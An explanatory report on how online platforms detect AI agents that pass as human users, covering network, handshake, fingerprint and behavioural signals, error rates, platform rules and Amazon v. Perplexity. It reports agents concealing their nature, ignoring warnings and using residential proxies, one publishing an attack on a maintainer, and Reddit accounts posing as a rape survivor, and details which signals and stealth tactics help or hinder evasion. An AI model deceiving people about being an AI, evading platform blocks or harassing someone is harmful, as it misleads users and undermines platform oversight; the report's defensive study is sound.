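# Detecting covert AI agents in online games, markets and forums

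## What a covert AI agent is and what a platform can observe

A covert AI agent is an AI system that operates an account on an online platform while presenting itself as a human user. The account may post in a forum, play ranked matches or place orders in a market. Moderators, game companies, exchanges and the security firms they hire look for such accounts using methods borrowed from bot detection, identity checks and anti-cheat enforcement. Detection has become harder since AI companies began to offer agents that use an ordinary web browser, because many older methods were designed to catch programs that worked faster than any person or in far greater volume.

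In one well-documented case, a new Wikipedia account named TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March 2026. It also created several new articles, working at about the pace of a human editor. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the prose as machine-written and flagged it on March 6. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account soon replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude and running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. It added a notice saying so to its user page, but an editor still blocked it.

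Before that reply, Wikipedia had little evidence. Each edit came with public text, a time and an account name. A few trusted volunteers can also see the IP address, which is the network address a request comes from, and the user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser and its version (Ladsgroup, 2022, *Privacy on Wikipedia in the cyberpunk future*). A game server receives moves and their timing, and an exchange receives orders. Any site can learn more by placing a script in its pages. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website whose script recorded the properties of each visitor's browser and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. These records describe a device and its inputs, but the platform still has to infer who decided what to write.

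A platform may never learn whether a suspected account is an AI agent. On March 19, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, relays that make a visitor's traffic appear to come from someone's home connection. It went quiet without declaring what it was, and editors blocked it on suspicion.

### Four kinds of participant

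A scripted bot follows fixed instructions and does not interpret what it sees. The bulk sign-ups that hit Mastodon, a network of independently run social media servers, in September 2026 look like the work of one. An administrator blocked sign-up requests whose user agent named a certain programming library, which stopped 59 attempts in about eight hours. IFTAS warned administrators in *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026) that the attack had changed approach several times within days and that each countermeasure soon failed. Presumably a person was rewriting the program to make these changes.

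Declared agents identify themselves as automated, either with a label, like the notice on TomWikiAssist's user page, or with a cryptographic signature that the site can check. Both are voluntary, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a missing declaration is not evidence that the user is human. A declaration also doesn't establish who is responsible for the account. In February 2026, an openly AI account called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, and published an attack on the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The agent's operator was unknown when the maintainer described the episode in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and came forward only later.

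A covert agent can run on exactly the same software as a declared one, but it passes as a person. It may invent a biography, or it may simply not disclose that it is an AI on a site where users are assumed to be people. TomWikiAssist was covert in this second, weaker sense until March 6 and declared from then on.

An AI-assisted person operates the account and takes some words, moves or decisions from an AI. Wikipedia permits a mild form of this. According to Reporters' Lab in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Wikipedia's 2026 guideline lets editors ask a language model to suggest refinements to their own writing and use some after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own.

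An assisted person is hard to distinguish from a covert agent when the human only approves what the model writes. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, told members that researchers from the University of Zurich had been running accounts there for months. The statement, preserved in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), quotes the researchers as saying that they wrote none of the comments but reviewed every one by hand. That included comments in which a model posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. These accounts were much closer to covert agents than to assisted people, because the humans only vetted the text, but they would probably have passed a test for the presence of a human.

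### How a browsing agent works

A browsing agent runs in a loop. Software gives a language model the user's instruction, a list of operations it may call, and the current state of the page, which can be the page's underlying structure (its tree of headings, buttons and fields), an annotated screenshot, or both. The model chooses an operation, such as clicking a button or entering text in a field. The software carries it out in a real browser and sends the changed page back to the model for the next step. Wang and colleagues tested seven such agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, on a mock flight booking, a shopping task and a forum reply. All seven completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes. Some of these agents run in the provider's cloud and others on the user's own computer. When an agent runs locally, the site receives a home IP address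 and a common browser's user-agent string, just as it would if the user were browsing.

### Presence, number of accounts and control

"Is this account human?" can mean at least three things: whether a person is present, whether each person holds only one account, or who makes the decisions. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others.

| Case | Is a person present? | One account per person? | Who makes the decisions? |
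|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who types posts under ten names | Yes | No | The person |
| A chess player who copies a chess program's moves | Yes | Yes | The program |
| The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview | Yes, as reviewer | No | A model wrote, people approved |
| TomWikiAssist | Apparently not | Unknown | The agent, on a general instruction |

Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three abuses that roughly match them: "sockpuppets", which are invented people; bot attacks, in which one actor runs many automated accounts and replaces those that a site suspends; and misleading agents, which misrepresent whose goals they serve. The paper proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and that an issuer grants to each person at most once. This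 works well for limiting the number of accounts, but it cannot show who chose the words an account later posts.

Operators also control their agents to varying degrees. TomWikiAssist wrote on its blog that its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval, Gizmodo reported. This is weak evidence, because the same post claimed weeks of editing before it was flagged, while The Wikipedian's chronology allows for only a few days. Some editors wondered whether a person was pretending to be a bot. One replied that it made no difference to how they should proceed. That is reasonable when deciding whether to block an account, but less so when counting agents.

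In a competitive game, it matters most whether a person or a program chooses the moves. A ranking is supposed to measure the player's skill, and a person who enters a program's moves by hand distorts it as much as one who leaves the program to play unattended. Proof that a person is present is therefore of little use. The number of accounts each person runs matters second most, mainly because a banned player can return under a new name or one operator can run dozens of characters to collect items for sale.

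Markets are different, because software has long made trading decisions there and often nobody objects. According to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Alpaca, a brokerage whose customers trade through a programming interface, attributed 30% of its monthly calls to agents in the first quarter of 2026, up from single digits a quarter earlier. The damage comes when one owner controls several accounts that look independent, because he can trade with himself to fake demand or buy up goods that the seller had limited to two per customer. So the first question in a market is how many accounts one owner controls, whether he operates them with software or by hand.

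For a discussion forum, the answer is the presence of a person who has some control over the words. How much control is a matter for the forum's rules. The r/changemyview moderators called their forum "a decidedly human space" and wrote that people do not come there to discuss their views with AI. On that view, members are owed a person who means what the post expresses. The Zurich reviewers were people and were present, but they did not meet that standard. Where a forum counts votes, the number of accounts also matters.

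### Error rates and the base rate

Whichever question a platform asks, its detector will miss some agents and flag some humans. Five figures describe how well it does:

- Recall is the share of agents that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of humans that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are agents.
- The F1 score combines precision and recall in one figure from 0 to 1. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low when either of them is low.
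- The base rate is the share of all accounts that are agents before anyone applies a test.

A moderator with a list of flagged accounts cares about precision, which depends heavily on the base rate. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision is *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

On a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, 1% of them agents, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 agents and 9,900 of the 990,000 humans. Its precision would be 49%, meaning that more than half of the flagged accounts would belong to people. The table varies the other assumptions and keeps recall at 95%.

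| Base rate | False positive rate | Agents flagged | Humans flagged | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 0.97 |

When agents are rare, lowering the false positive rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. In the first row, perfect recall would increase precision only from 49% to about 50%.

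The bottom row shows why laboratory results can mislead. Experiments need plenty of agents to study, so agents make up a much larger share of their samples than of a platform's accounts. The FP-Agent data contain 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents and 546 from humans, a base rate of 93%. Precision and F1 scores from such a sample do not carry over to a site where one account in a hundred is an agent. Recall and the false positive rate can carry over if the sessions resemble real ones, but a small human sample measures the false positive rate only coarsely. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, or roughly 109 human sessions, so each wrong flag adds 0.9 percentage points to the measured rate, and the test cannot distinguish the first row of the table from the second.

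### Why traffic figures do not supply the base rate

A platform needs a base rate to estimate its own precision, and published figures on bot traffic are an apparent source. Bots made 35.49% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, according to provisional Cloudflare data compiled in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). Cloudflare's network carries more than a fifth of the web. A larger Cloudflare figure, 57.5% in June, led to headlines that bots had overtaken people, but Osmonbekov describes it as a share of webpage requests. The two figures probably differ because a person's browser follows each page request with many more, for images and scripts, that a crawler can skip.

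Neither figure is a count of accounts. An IBM engineer notes in IBM's *The web's top user?* that one question to a research agent can set off 20 searches. Most of the programs involved never log in anywhere. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, which includes search eng crawlers that identify themselves, and Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 served to collect training data for AI. Agents that click and fill in forms made up about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, even after growing 7,851% in a year, according to data from the security firm HUMAN Security summarised in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*.

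The count also misses the accounts a platform most wants to know about, because an agent that passes for a person is counted as human. The classification also shifts. On September 24, 2026, Cloudflare's bot share jumped by about two points in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and TechnologyChecker suspects a change in what Cloudflare labels as automated.

Operators of agents can provide counts of accounts, which is the right unit. iLands, a company whose users create AI agents, reports that 5,210 of them had acted on the social network X by October 23, 2026, but doesn't state how many of the accounts carry a label. An operator whose agents pass as people has no reason to publish such a number. A platform therefore has to assume a range of base rates. As the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the same detector's precision rises from 9% to 49%.

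## Setting the rule: which automation to forbid, label or allow

A detector may show that an account is automated, but the platform's rules determine whether that is an offence. A platform has roughly four options. It can ban all automation, allow automated accounts that carry a label, allow agents that act for a named user who is responsible for them, or regulate conduct regardless of who or what is acting. Under each option, the platform must establish something different about a suspected account.

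| Rule | What the platform must establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all automation | That software is acting, not a person | Shuts out harmless uses and depends most on detection |
| Allow labelled accounts | That an account without a label is automated | Dishonest operators leave the label off |
| Allow agents for a named user | Who holds the account and answers for it | Doesn't show who makes the decisions |
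| Regulate conduct | What the account did | Misses cases where the only harm is that no person is there |

The case for a total ban is strongest in ranked games, which are meant to test the player's own skill. Labelling a program or naming its owner doesn't make up for the rating points a player loses to it. Conduct rules don't help much either, since the program's moves are all legal. Labelled bots can still play in a separate pool where nobody's ranking is at stake.

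A ticket seller worries mainly about speed and hoarding. A ban on automation deals with speed, but it also turns away a fan who asks an assistant to buy two seats while she is at work. A lottery among registered buyers would remove the advantage of speed without banning anything. A cap on tickets per buyer deals with hoarding, whether a broker uses employees or software, provided the seller can tell buyers apart. So a conduct rule combined with a named-user requirement fits best. Ticket sellers have also sued the makers of the software. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As Goldman understands the murky facts, RMG supplied brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster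 would block fewer of them.

A total ban on automation is hardly practical on a trading venue, because software already places many legitimate orders there. Other traders would gain little from a public label, but the venue needs to know who owns each account so it can stop a malfunctioning program and notice when one owner is on both sides of a trade. Faked demand misleads other traders whether a person or an agent places the orders, which makes this the clearest case for regulating conduct.

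Forums are harder to set rules for, because members disagree about what they are owed. Where people come for information, a labelled agent may be welcome, and readers can discount what it posts. Where they come to argue with other people, as on r/changemyview, even a labelled agent defeats the purpose. Conduct rules cover only part of the problem. A rule against invented biographies would have prohibited the Zurich researchers' fake trauma counsellor, but would have allowed an AI comment with a sensible argument and no claims about its author.

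### The r/opensource ban

In late October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for open source software, adopted a near-total ban on AI projects. According to Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, they no longer accept projects that are written by AI, use AI or are "intended for AI". The ban applies to the software people share, whoever runs the account, but it raises the same enforcement problem as a ban on agents. When asked how moderators would distinguish a project written by AI from one whose author had used a model to check for bugs, the moderator who announced the rules replied that there was no "objective" way and that removals would be at moderators' discretion.

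The moderators also set conditions that are mostly easier to check. A project must be at least a year old, with an open source licence, an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. Whoever posts it needs a Reddit account at least a year old and a substantial record of contributions. These conditions don't measure AI use, and one user who had maintained a package for nine years without any AI no longer qualified because the package had no other contributors. More than a dozen commenters asked whether the ban now covered the Linux kernel, since its creator, Linus Torvalds, uses AI in kernel work.

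The rules also told people who don't speak English to find another community, because moderators could not distinguish AI-written text from AI-translated text. Another moderator publicly objected to that rule and its wording. Registered nonprofits can skip the age and account requirements if they get approval first, but anyone else who asks for an exception after trying to post receives a permanent ban. The moderators expected about 20 such requests a day, which would be a burden on volunteers, but the rule also removes the main way of correcting a mistake.

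### How an agent signs its requests

A platform that allows declared agents needs some way to check the declaration. Anyone can copy the user-agent string of a well-behaved agent. Web Bot Auth is a proposed method by which an agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which makes impersonation much harder. Meunier (2025) presented it to the engineers who maintain HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing specification for signing web messages. On September 1, 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, took on the proposal as Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). It is still a draft, so details may change, but the procedure has four steps:

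1. The agent's provider creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to compute a signature over parts of the request, such as the site's name and the time. It sends the signature along with a line called Signature-Agent, which gives the location of the directory.
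3. The site looks up the directory, or a copy it has stored, and finds the matching public key.
4. The site checks the signature with that key. If the signature is valid, the request came from a holder of the private key and nobody has altered the signed parts. The site then decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down or refuse it.

A companion proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let providers publish an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. This could help with the decision in the last step, but the provider writes the card, and a valid signature doesn't prove that the stated purpose is true.

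The signature also identifies the wrong party for some rules. The private key belongs to the bot's provider, according to the drafts' public repository, thibmeu's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots Drafts*. A valid signature may therefore show which company's agent sent a request but not which customer gave the order. A ticket seller that allows agents for named users would still need the customer to log in.

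The larger limit is that signing, like any declaration, is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues note that even harmless operators may not do it consistently. Unsigned requests therefore come from people, from honest agents whose providers haven't adopted the method, and from covert agents, and a site can't tell from a missing signature which of these a visitor is. Even if every honest provider adopted signing, the number of covert agents among the unsigned visitors would stay the same. Signing is useful for giving known agents access on agreed terms, and a site could admit only signed agents to an interface built for them. But it can't require signatures from everyone without locking out people with ordinary browsers.

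### Amazon v. Perplexity

Legitimate companies may also want to leave their agents undeclared, because a site can easily block an agent it recognises. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise such products in its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued a few days later.

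In its case against Perplexity, Amazon demands both disclosure and control. It argued that Perplexity had entered where it was expressly told not to, and that doing so with "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also said that Perplexity's assistant worsened the shopping experience and posed security risks. Perplexity called the legal threat bullying and a danger to user choice. It argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, and that Amazon cared more about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security, which Amazon disputed (FindLaw gives both positions).

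A shop's demand that agents identify themselves is separate from its demand that they get permission. A shop can reasonably want to know when software is operating a customer's account, if only to investigate a disputed order. Whether it should be able to refuse every such agent is less clear, because the customer has chosen the agent and is paying for the goods. But Amazon had already refused permission, so Perplexity would probably have lost access if it had disclosed its agent.

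The courts have mostly considered a narrower question, whether Perplexity broke anti-hacking law. In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, on the ground that Comet entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon paused the order. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation, and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that Amazon's reading of the law would deter journalism and research.

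On August 4 the appeals court threw out the injunction. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling depended heavily on the assistant's technical design. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded from this that the user accessed Amazon, with Perplexity's help. They said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose provider's servers contacted the site directly. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the claim that the assistant might not pick the best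 price.

The ruling doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. It leaves contract and tort claims open, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. On September 10 the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation could matter because the August decision rested on the judges' understanding of how the assistant worked.

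Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before. It objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to as customers. A platform in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, can thus still write a rule against agents, but it can most easily enforce that rule against its own users. Goldman warns that people could accidentally incur legal liability if every site they visit has its own access rules.

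### Setting the threshold by cost

Even with a clear rule, a platform rarely knows that an account has broken it, so it has to decide how probable a violation must be before it acts. That threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that an account is a forbidden agent, *M* the harm from missing an agent and *W* the harm from wrongly barring a person. Barring the account does less expected harm than leaving it alone when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*).

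Suppose a missed agent in a prize tournament costs the other players $2,000 on average, and a wrongly barred player loses $500 in fees and possible winnings. On a casual forum, a missed agent might waste $10 worth of readers' time, while wrongly barring a member does $90 of harm to the member and the discussion. Each platform has 1,000 accounts, ten of them agents, and uses the detector from the earlier example, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On average, the detector flags 9.5 agents and 9.9 people on each platform.

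| | Prize tournament | Casual forum |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed agent | $2,000 | $10 |
| Cost of wrongly barring a person | $500 | $90 |
| Bar an account if the probability exceeds | 20% | 90% |
| Total cost of barring every flagged account | $5,950 | $896 |
| Total cost of barring nobody | $20,000 | $100 |

A flagged account has a 49% chance of being an agent on either platform. That is high enough to justify barring flagged accounts from the tournament but far too low for the forum, where barring them would do nine times as much damage as ignoring the flags. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the forum's cost of acting would fall to about $94, and barring flagged accounts would be barely worthwhile.

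These amounts are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If a public accusation of cheating would cost a professional player $10,000, the tournament's threshold rises from 20% to 83%, and the same flag no longer justifies a ban. Withholding the prize during a review would do less harm to an innocent player, so the organisers could do that on weaker evidence. The forum's threshold falls if the agents work together, since fifty accounts that jointly push one product or swing votes do more damage than fifty acting separately.

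The threshold also depends on whose interests the platform considers. On r/opensource, moderators spend their own time on unwanted projects and appeals, while wrongful exclusions mostly hurt solo maintainers and people who write through a translator. Moderators who consider only their own workload will set the threshold for exclusion too low.

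## Signals from the connection, the browser, the keyboard and the mouse

A website collects information about a visitor in stages. It first receives the network address, then a handshake that sets up the encrypted connection, then a request with several lines of text about the browser. Scripts in the page then record details of the device and how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. The later signals usually reveal more, but they take longer to collect. An account that trades or posts through a programming interface produces no keyboard or mouse data.

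Three experiments from 2026 cover most of this sequence. All used purpose-built websites, so the researchers knew who or what was behind each visit. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026) sent six agents and six older automation tools to pages with different defences and analysed 1,383 visits. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (*Whose Agent Are You?*, 2026) recorded 30 sessions from each of six agents and three crawlers (programs that fetch pages in bulk), plus one session from each of 30 people. Wang and colleagues compared seven agents with 56 undergraduates who did the same three tasks.

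### Network address

A site can look up which company's network an IP address belongs to, whether that network is a data centre and whether the address has a record of abuse. Agents that run in a provider's cloud sometimes stand out in these checks. Fayolle and colleagues checked their visitors' addresses with a commercial reputation service, which classed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as data-centre addresses. For two other cloud agents, Skyvern and the standard cloud version of Browser Use, the figure was only 1% to 2%, because both used home internet connections in the United States. Each used more than 30 networks. The agents on the researchers' own computers shared the researchers' address.

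Blocking an IP address can also block innocent users. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that a single address may represent hundreds or even thousands of people, because internet providers share addresses among customers and VPNs and other relays combine many people's traffic. The harm to innocent users is worst in developing regions. An employee who uses a company VPN may also appear to be connecting from a data centre.

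An IP address with a good reputation can also keep crude automation from being blocked. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode did not stop cURL, a simple download tool, even though every request included the tool's name. Fayolle and colleagues think this was because they sent the requests from a university with a good reputation.

### Handshake and request headers

To open an encrypted connection, a browser sends a message listing the encryption methods and optional features it supports. The list and its order depend on the software, so a site can condense them into a short code, such as the widely used JA4 fingerprint, and compare it with the codes of known programs. This works very well on crawlers that don't use a browser. Kang and colleagues could identify all three of their browserless crawlers from this opening handshake alone.

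Identifying software by its handshake works less well on agents, because most of them operate Chrome or a closely related browser and so send a Chrome handshake. Fayolle and colleagues found only 21 different handshake codes across all their tools and browsers, and the agents on local computers often had the same code as a person using Chrome. ChatGPT Agent was an exception. Its handshake listed 28 encryption methods, an unusually large number, and few optional features, and no other tool in the study had the same code.

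A difference in the handshake may also come from the computer rather than the agent. In Kang's tests, the agents fell into two groups by which encryption method they listed first. Chrome's underlying software changes that order depending on whether the processor has special hardware for one of the methods, so the grouping probably reflects the machines the agents ran on. A person with an old or cheap computer would presumably fall into the same group as four of the agents.

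Kang and colleagues found clearer differences in the request headers, the lines in which a browser gives its name and version, the user's preferred language and the purpose of the request. Four of the six agents almost always left out the language line, and the same four identified themselves as a browser running without a visible window. Browser Use included the language, but 89% of its requests combined headers in ways that a real browser would not. Skyvern's headers were closest to those of a person's browser.

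Neither study can show how often honest visitors would look odd at this stage. To keep participants' addresses out of the records, Kang and colleagues had people use a laptop belonging to the research team, so a classifier could identify the human sessions by recognising the laptop. When the researchers removed features that might reveal the machine or its network, the F1 score for identifying humans from the handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Fayolle's human visits came from only two Linux computers, so they don't represent the public either.

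### Browser fingerprint

After the page loads, a script can read the browser's screen size, time zone, installed fonts, number of processor cores and many other properties, which together form the browser fingerprint. Wang and colleagues derived 418 features from the fingerprint and 50 from behaviour.

Cloud agents often have distinctive fingerprints because they run on standardised remote machines. Wang's team and Fayolle's team both found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an odd combination for a home computer. Wang's team also found that the agent listed only one font, Calibri. Manus, Meta's agent, usually reported a Linux machine with no installed fonts and its clock set to universal time.

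Local agents use the browser and device of whoever runs them. On Wang's Mac, three of them (OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome) had identical fingerprints, and the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. Such mix-ups are the main reason browser fingerprints alone gave an F1 score of only about 0.82. None of the students shared a fingerprint with an agent, because the students used their own computers and the agents ran on the laboratory's. If a student had installed Claude for Chrome, the agent would have had that student's fingerprint, so Wang and colleagues warn against expecting the same separation in practice.

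The fingerprint of a local agent identifies a computer but doesn't show whether its owner is using it. Fingerprints are more useful against an operator who runs many accounts from identical cloud machines, although matching fingerprints can also come from thirty students using identical computers in a school computer room. People who work through a remote desktop, or who use a privacy browser that hides their fonts and time zone, may also resemble cloud agents.

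Some automation tools alter the properties they report, which can produce contradictions that a site can look for. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers bought traffic from 20 bot services, which evaded detection 45% to 53% of the time. Checking for contradictions cut that evasion by 45% to 48%. The "stealth" modes that Fayolle and colleagues tested often made agents easier to detect. The cloud version of Browser Use passed a Google check with its stealth mode off but failed it with the mode on, partly because its traffic then came from data centres with a poor reputation. A contradiction doesn't prove deception, however, since a traveller's laptop may still be set to the time zone at home.

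### Typing, scrolling and pointing

Behavioural signals come from how a visitor uses the page. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), a guide for scientists who run studies online, recommends logging the time between key presses, how long each key stays down, how often participants press backspace, where the pointer moves and rests, and when participants switch to another window. Very smooth or uniform patterns may indicate automation, although newer models introduce small variations in their mouse movements.

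Wang and colleagues found large differences in typing. In the table, a dash means that the agent produced no keystrokes of that kind.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Average gap between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Mostly typing | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | Typing, but only the last 20 characters of longer texts | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
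| Manus | Typing | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Filling the field directly, or typing when told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasting with a keyboard shortcut | – | 66.6 ms |
| Comet | Pasting | – | 3.0 ms |
| Atlas | Pasting | – | – |

The students' rhythm also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds in the gap between keys, compared with less than one millisecond for every agent that typed. Students often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. Manus and Skyvern pressed delete about as often as people did, which made corrections a less reliable clue. Manus did so before filling in a field, apparently to clear it, while Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted all of it and typed an equivalent one.

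When a person scrolls, the page usually moves continuously, but when the agents scrolled, it jumped. Some agents jumped straight to the button or field they needed, probably because they could find it in the page's underlying structure. Others moved down in steps, which fits an agent that takes a screenshot, examines it and decides whether to continue. The students generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent did more of both than the students, so a site cannot treat extensive scrolling as a sign of a human reader.

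The pointer gave one of the strongest signals. A hand on a mouse produces a continuous stream of small movements that curve and change direction. Wang's agents produced no movement between clicks, and the pointer just appeared at the next target. But this behaviour is specific to certain products at a certain time. Kang's tests included newer models and versions of Claude and Gemini that operate a screen by mouse and keyboard. These agents moved the pointer between targets and entered text key by key.

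Many honest users would also look unusual by these measures. A phone has no mouse pointer, and people who navigate by keyboard may never move one, perhaps because they are blind or cannot hold a mouse steady. Password managers and dictation software insert whole strings at once. A careful forum member may write a long reply in a word processor and paste it in, just as three of the seven agents would. Such pasting is a concern because the presence of a paste was the most important behavioural feature in Wang's combined classifier. The classifier weighs many features, so one paste would not necessarily lead to a wrong flag. However, a sample of undergraduates is unlikely to include many people who depend on a keyboard or screen reader.

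### How well the signals work together

All three teams trained classifiers to identify each visitor as a person or a specific agent, such as Skyvern or Manus. The F1 scores are averaged over all these labels, so mistaking one agent for another counts as an error, even though a moderator might not care about the difference.

| Signals used | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
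|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.54 | – | – |
| Handshake | 0.42 | 0.74 | – |
| Request headers | – | 0.79 | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 0.85 | – |
| Browser fingerprint | 0.93 | – | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | – | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| All signals collected | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Detection from behaviour appears almost perfect in both studies that measured it, but the test conditions made it easier. In Kang's experiment, four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 sessions, and the behavioural features included which pages a visitor had opened. A classifier could use the skipped page to tell those four from everyone else, but this pattern is an accident of the test and would not help a forum.

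Wang and colleagues ran a harder test by training the classifier on two tasks and testing it on the third. With behaviour alone, the F1 score fell from 0.999 to 0.80 on the forum reply, 0.74 on the shopping task and 0.63 on the flight booking. The tasks call for different actions, since booking a flight involves many short fields and menus, while a forum reply involves one long text. The score also counts confusion between agents, so it doesn't measure how many agents passed as people. Still, the drop means that a platform can't expect a classifier trained on one website to work on another. The platform would probably have to run known agents on its own pages and train on those sessions.

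Adding the browser fingerprint kept the score above 0.93 on every unseen task. However, the agents ran on the same few machines in all three tasks, and the students used their own computers throughout, so the classifier had already been trained on most of the browsers in the test. Combining the two kinds of signal is likely to help less when a covert agent runs on an unfamiliar computer.

The time detection takes also limits what a site can do with the result. Wang's behavioural classifier took roughly three minutes to reach its best performance, by which time most agents had finished their task. Adding the browser fingerprint cut this to about one minute. Kang and colleagues obtained an F1 score of just over 0.6 after a visitor's first three requests, when there was hardly any behaviour to measure. A forum can review a post after it appears, but a shop that sells out in thirty seconds has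 to rely on the visitor's address, connection handshake and browser.

The small human samples also leave the false positive rate uncertain. Wang's combined classifier made no errors on its test data, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 2.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. On a forum where 1% of accounts are agents, a 2.7% rate would mean that only 27% of flagged accounts were agents, even if the classifier caught every agent. The real uncertainty is greater, because each student contributed several sessions and one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. For Kang's 30 people, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10%.

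### Automation software as the source of the signal

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) did not find that behavioural detectors pick up something about how a language model works, such as the pauses while it decides what to do, though they had expected to. They had Claude operate Chrome through Playwright, a common tool that lets programs control a browser, and recorded 1,025 sessions covering ten tasks, from filling in forms to reading Wikipedia. For comparison, they used more than 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and 5,000 simulated sessions of scripted bots.

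The researchers first trained four detectors to separate people from scripted bots, with no agents in the training data, and then tested them on agents. One neural network classified 39.1% of the agents as human, another 34.5%, and a method based on decision trees 30%. A different tree-based method classified none of them as human. When the researchers added agents to the training data as a third class, three types of model identified every agent in all 30 runs and did not label any person or bot as an agent.

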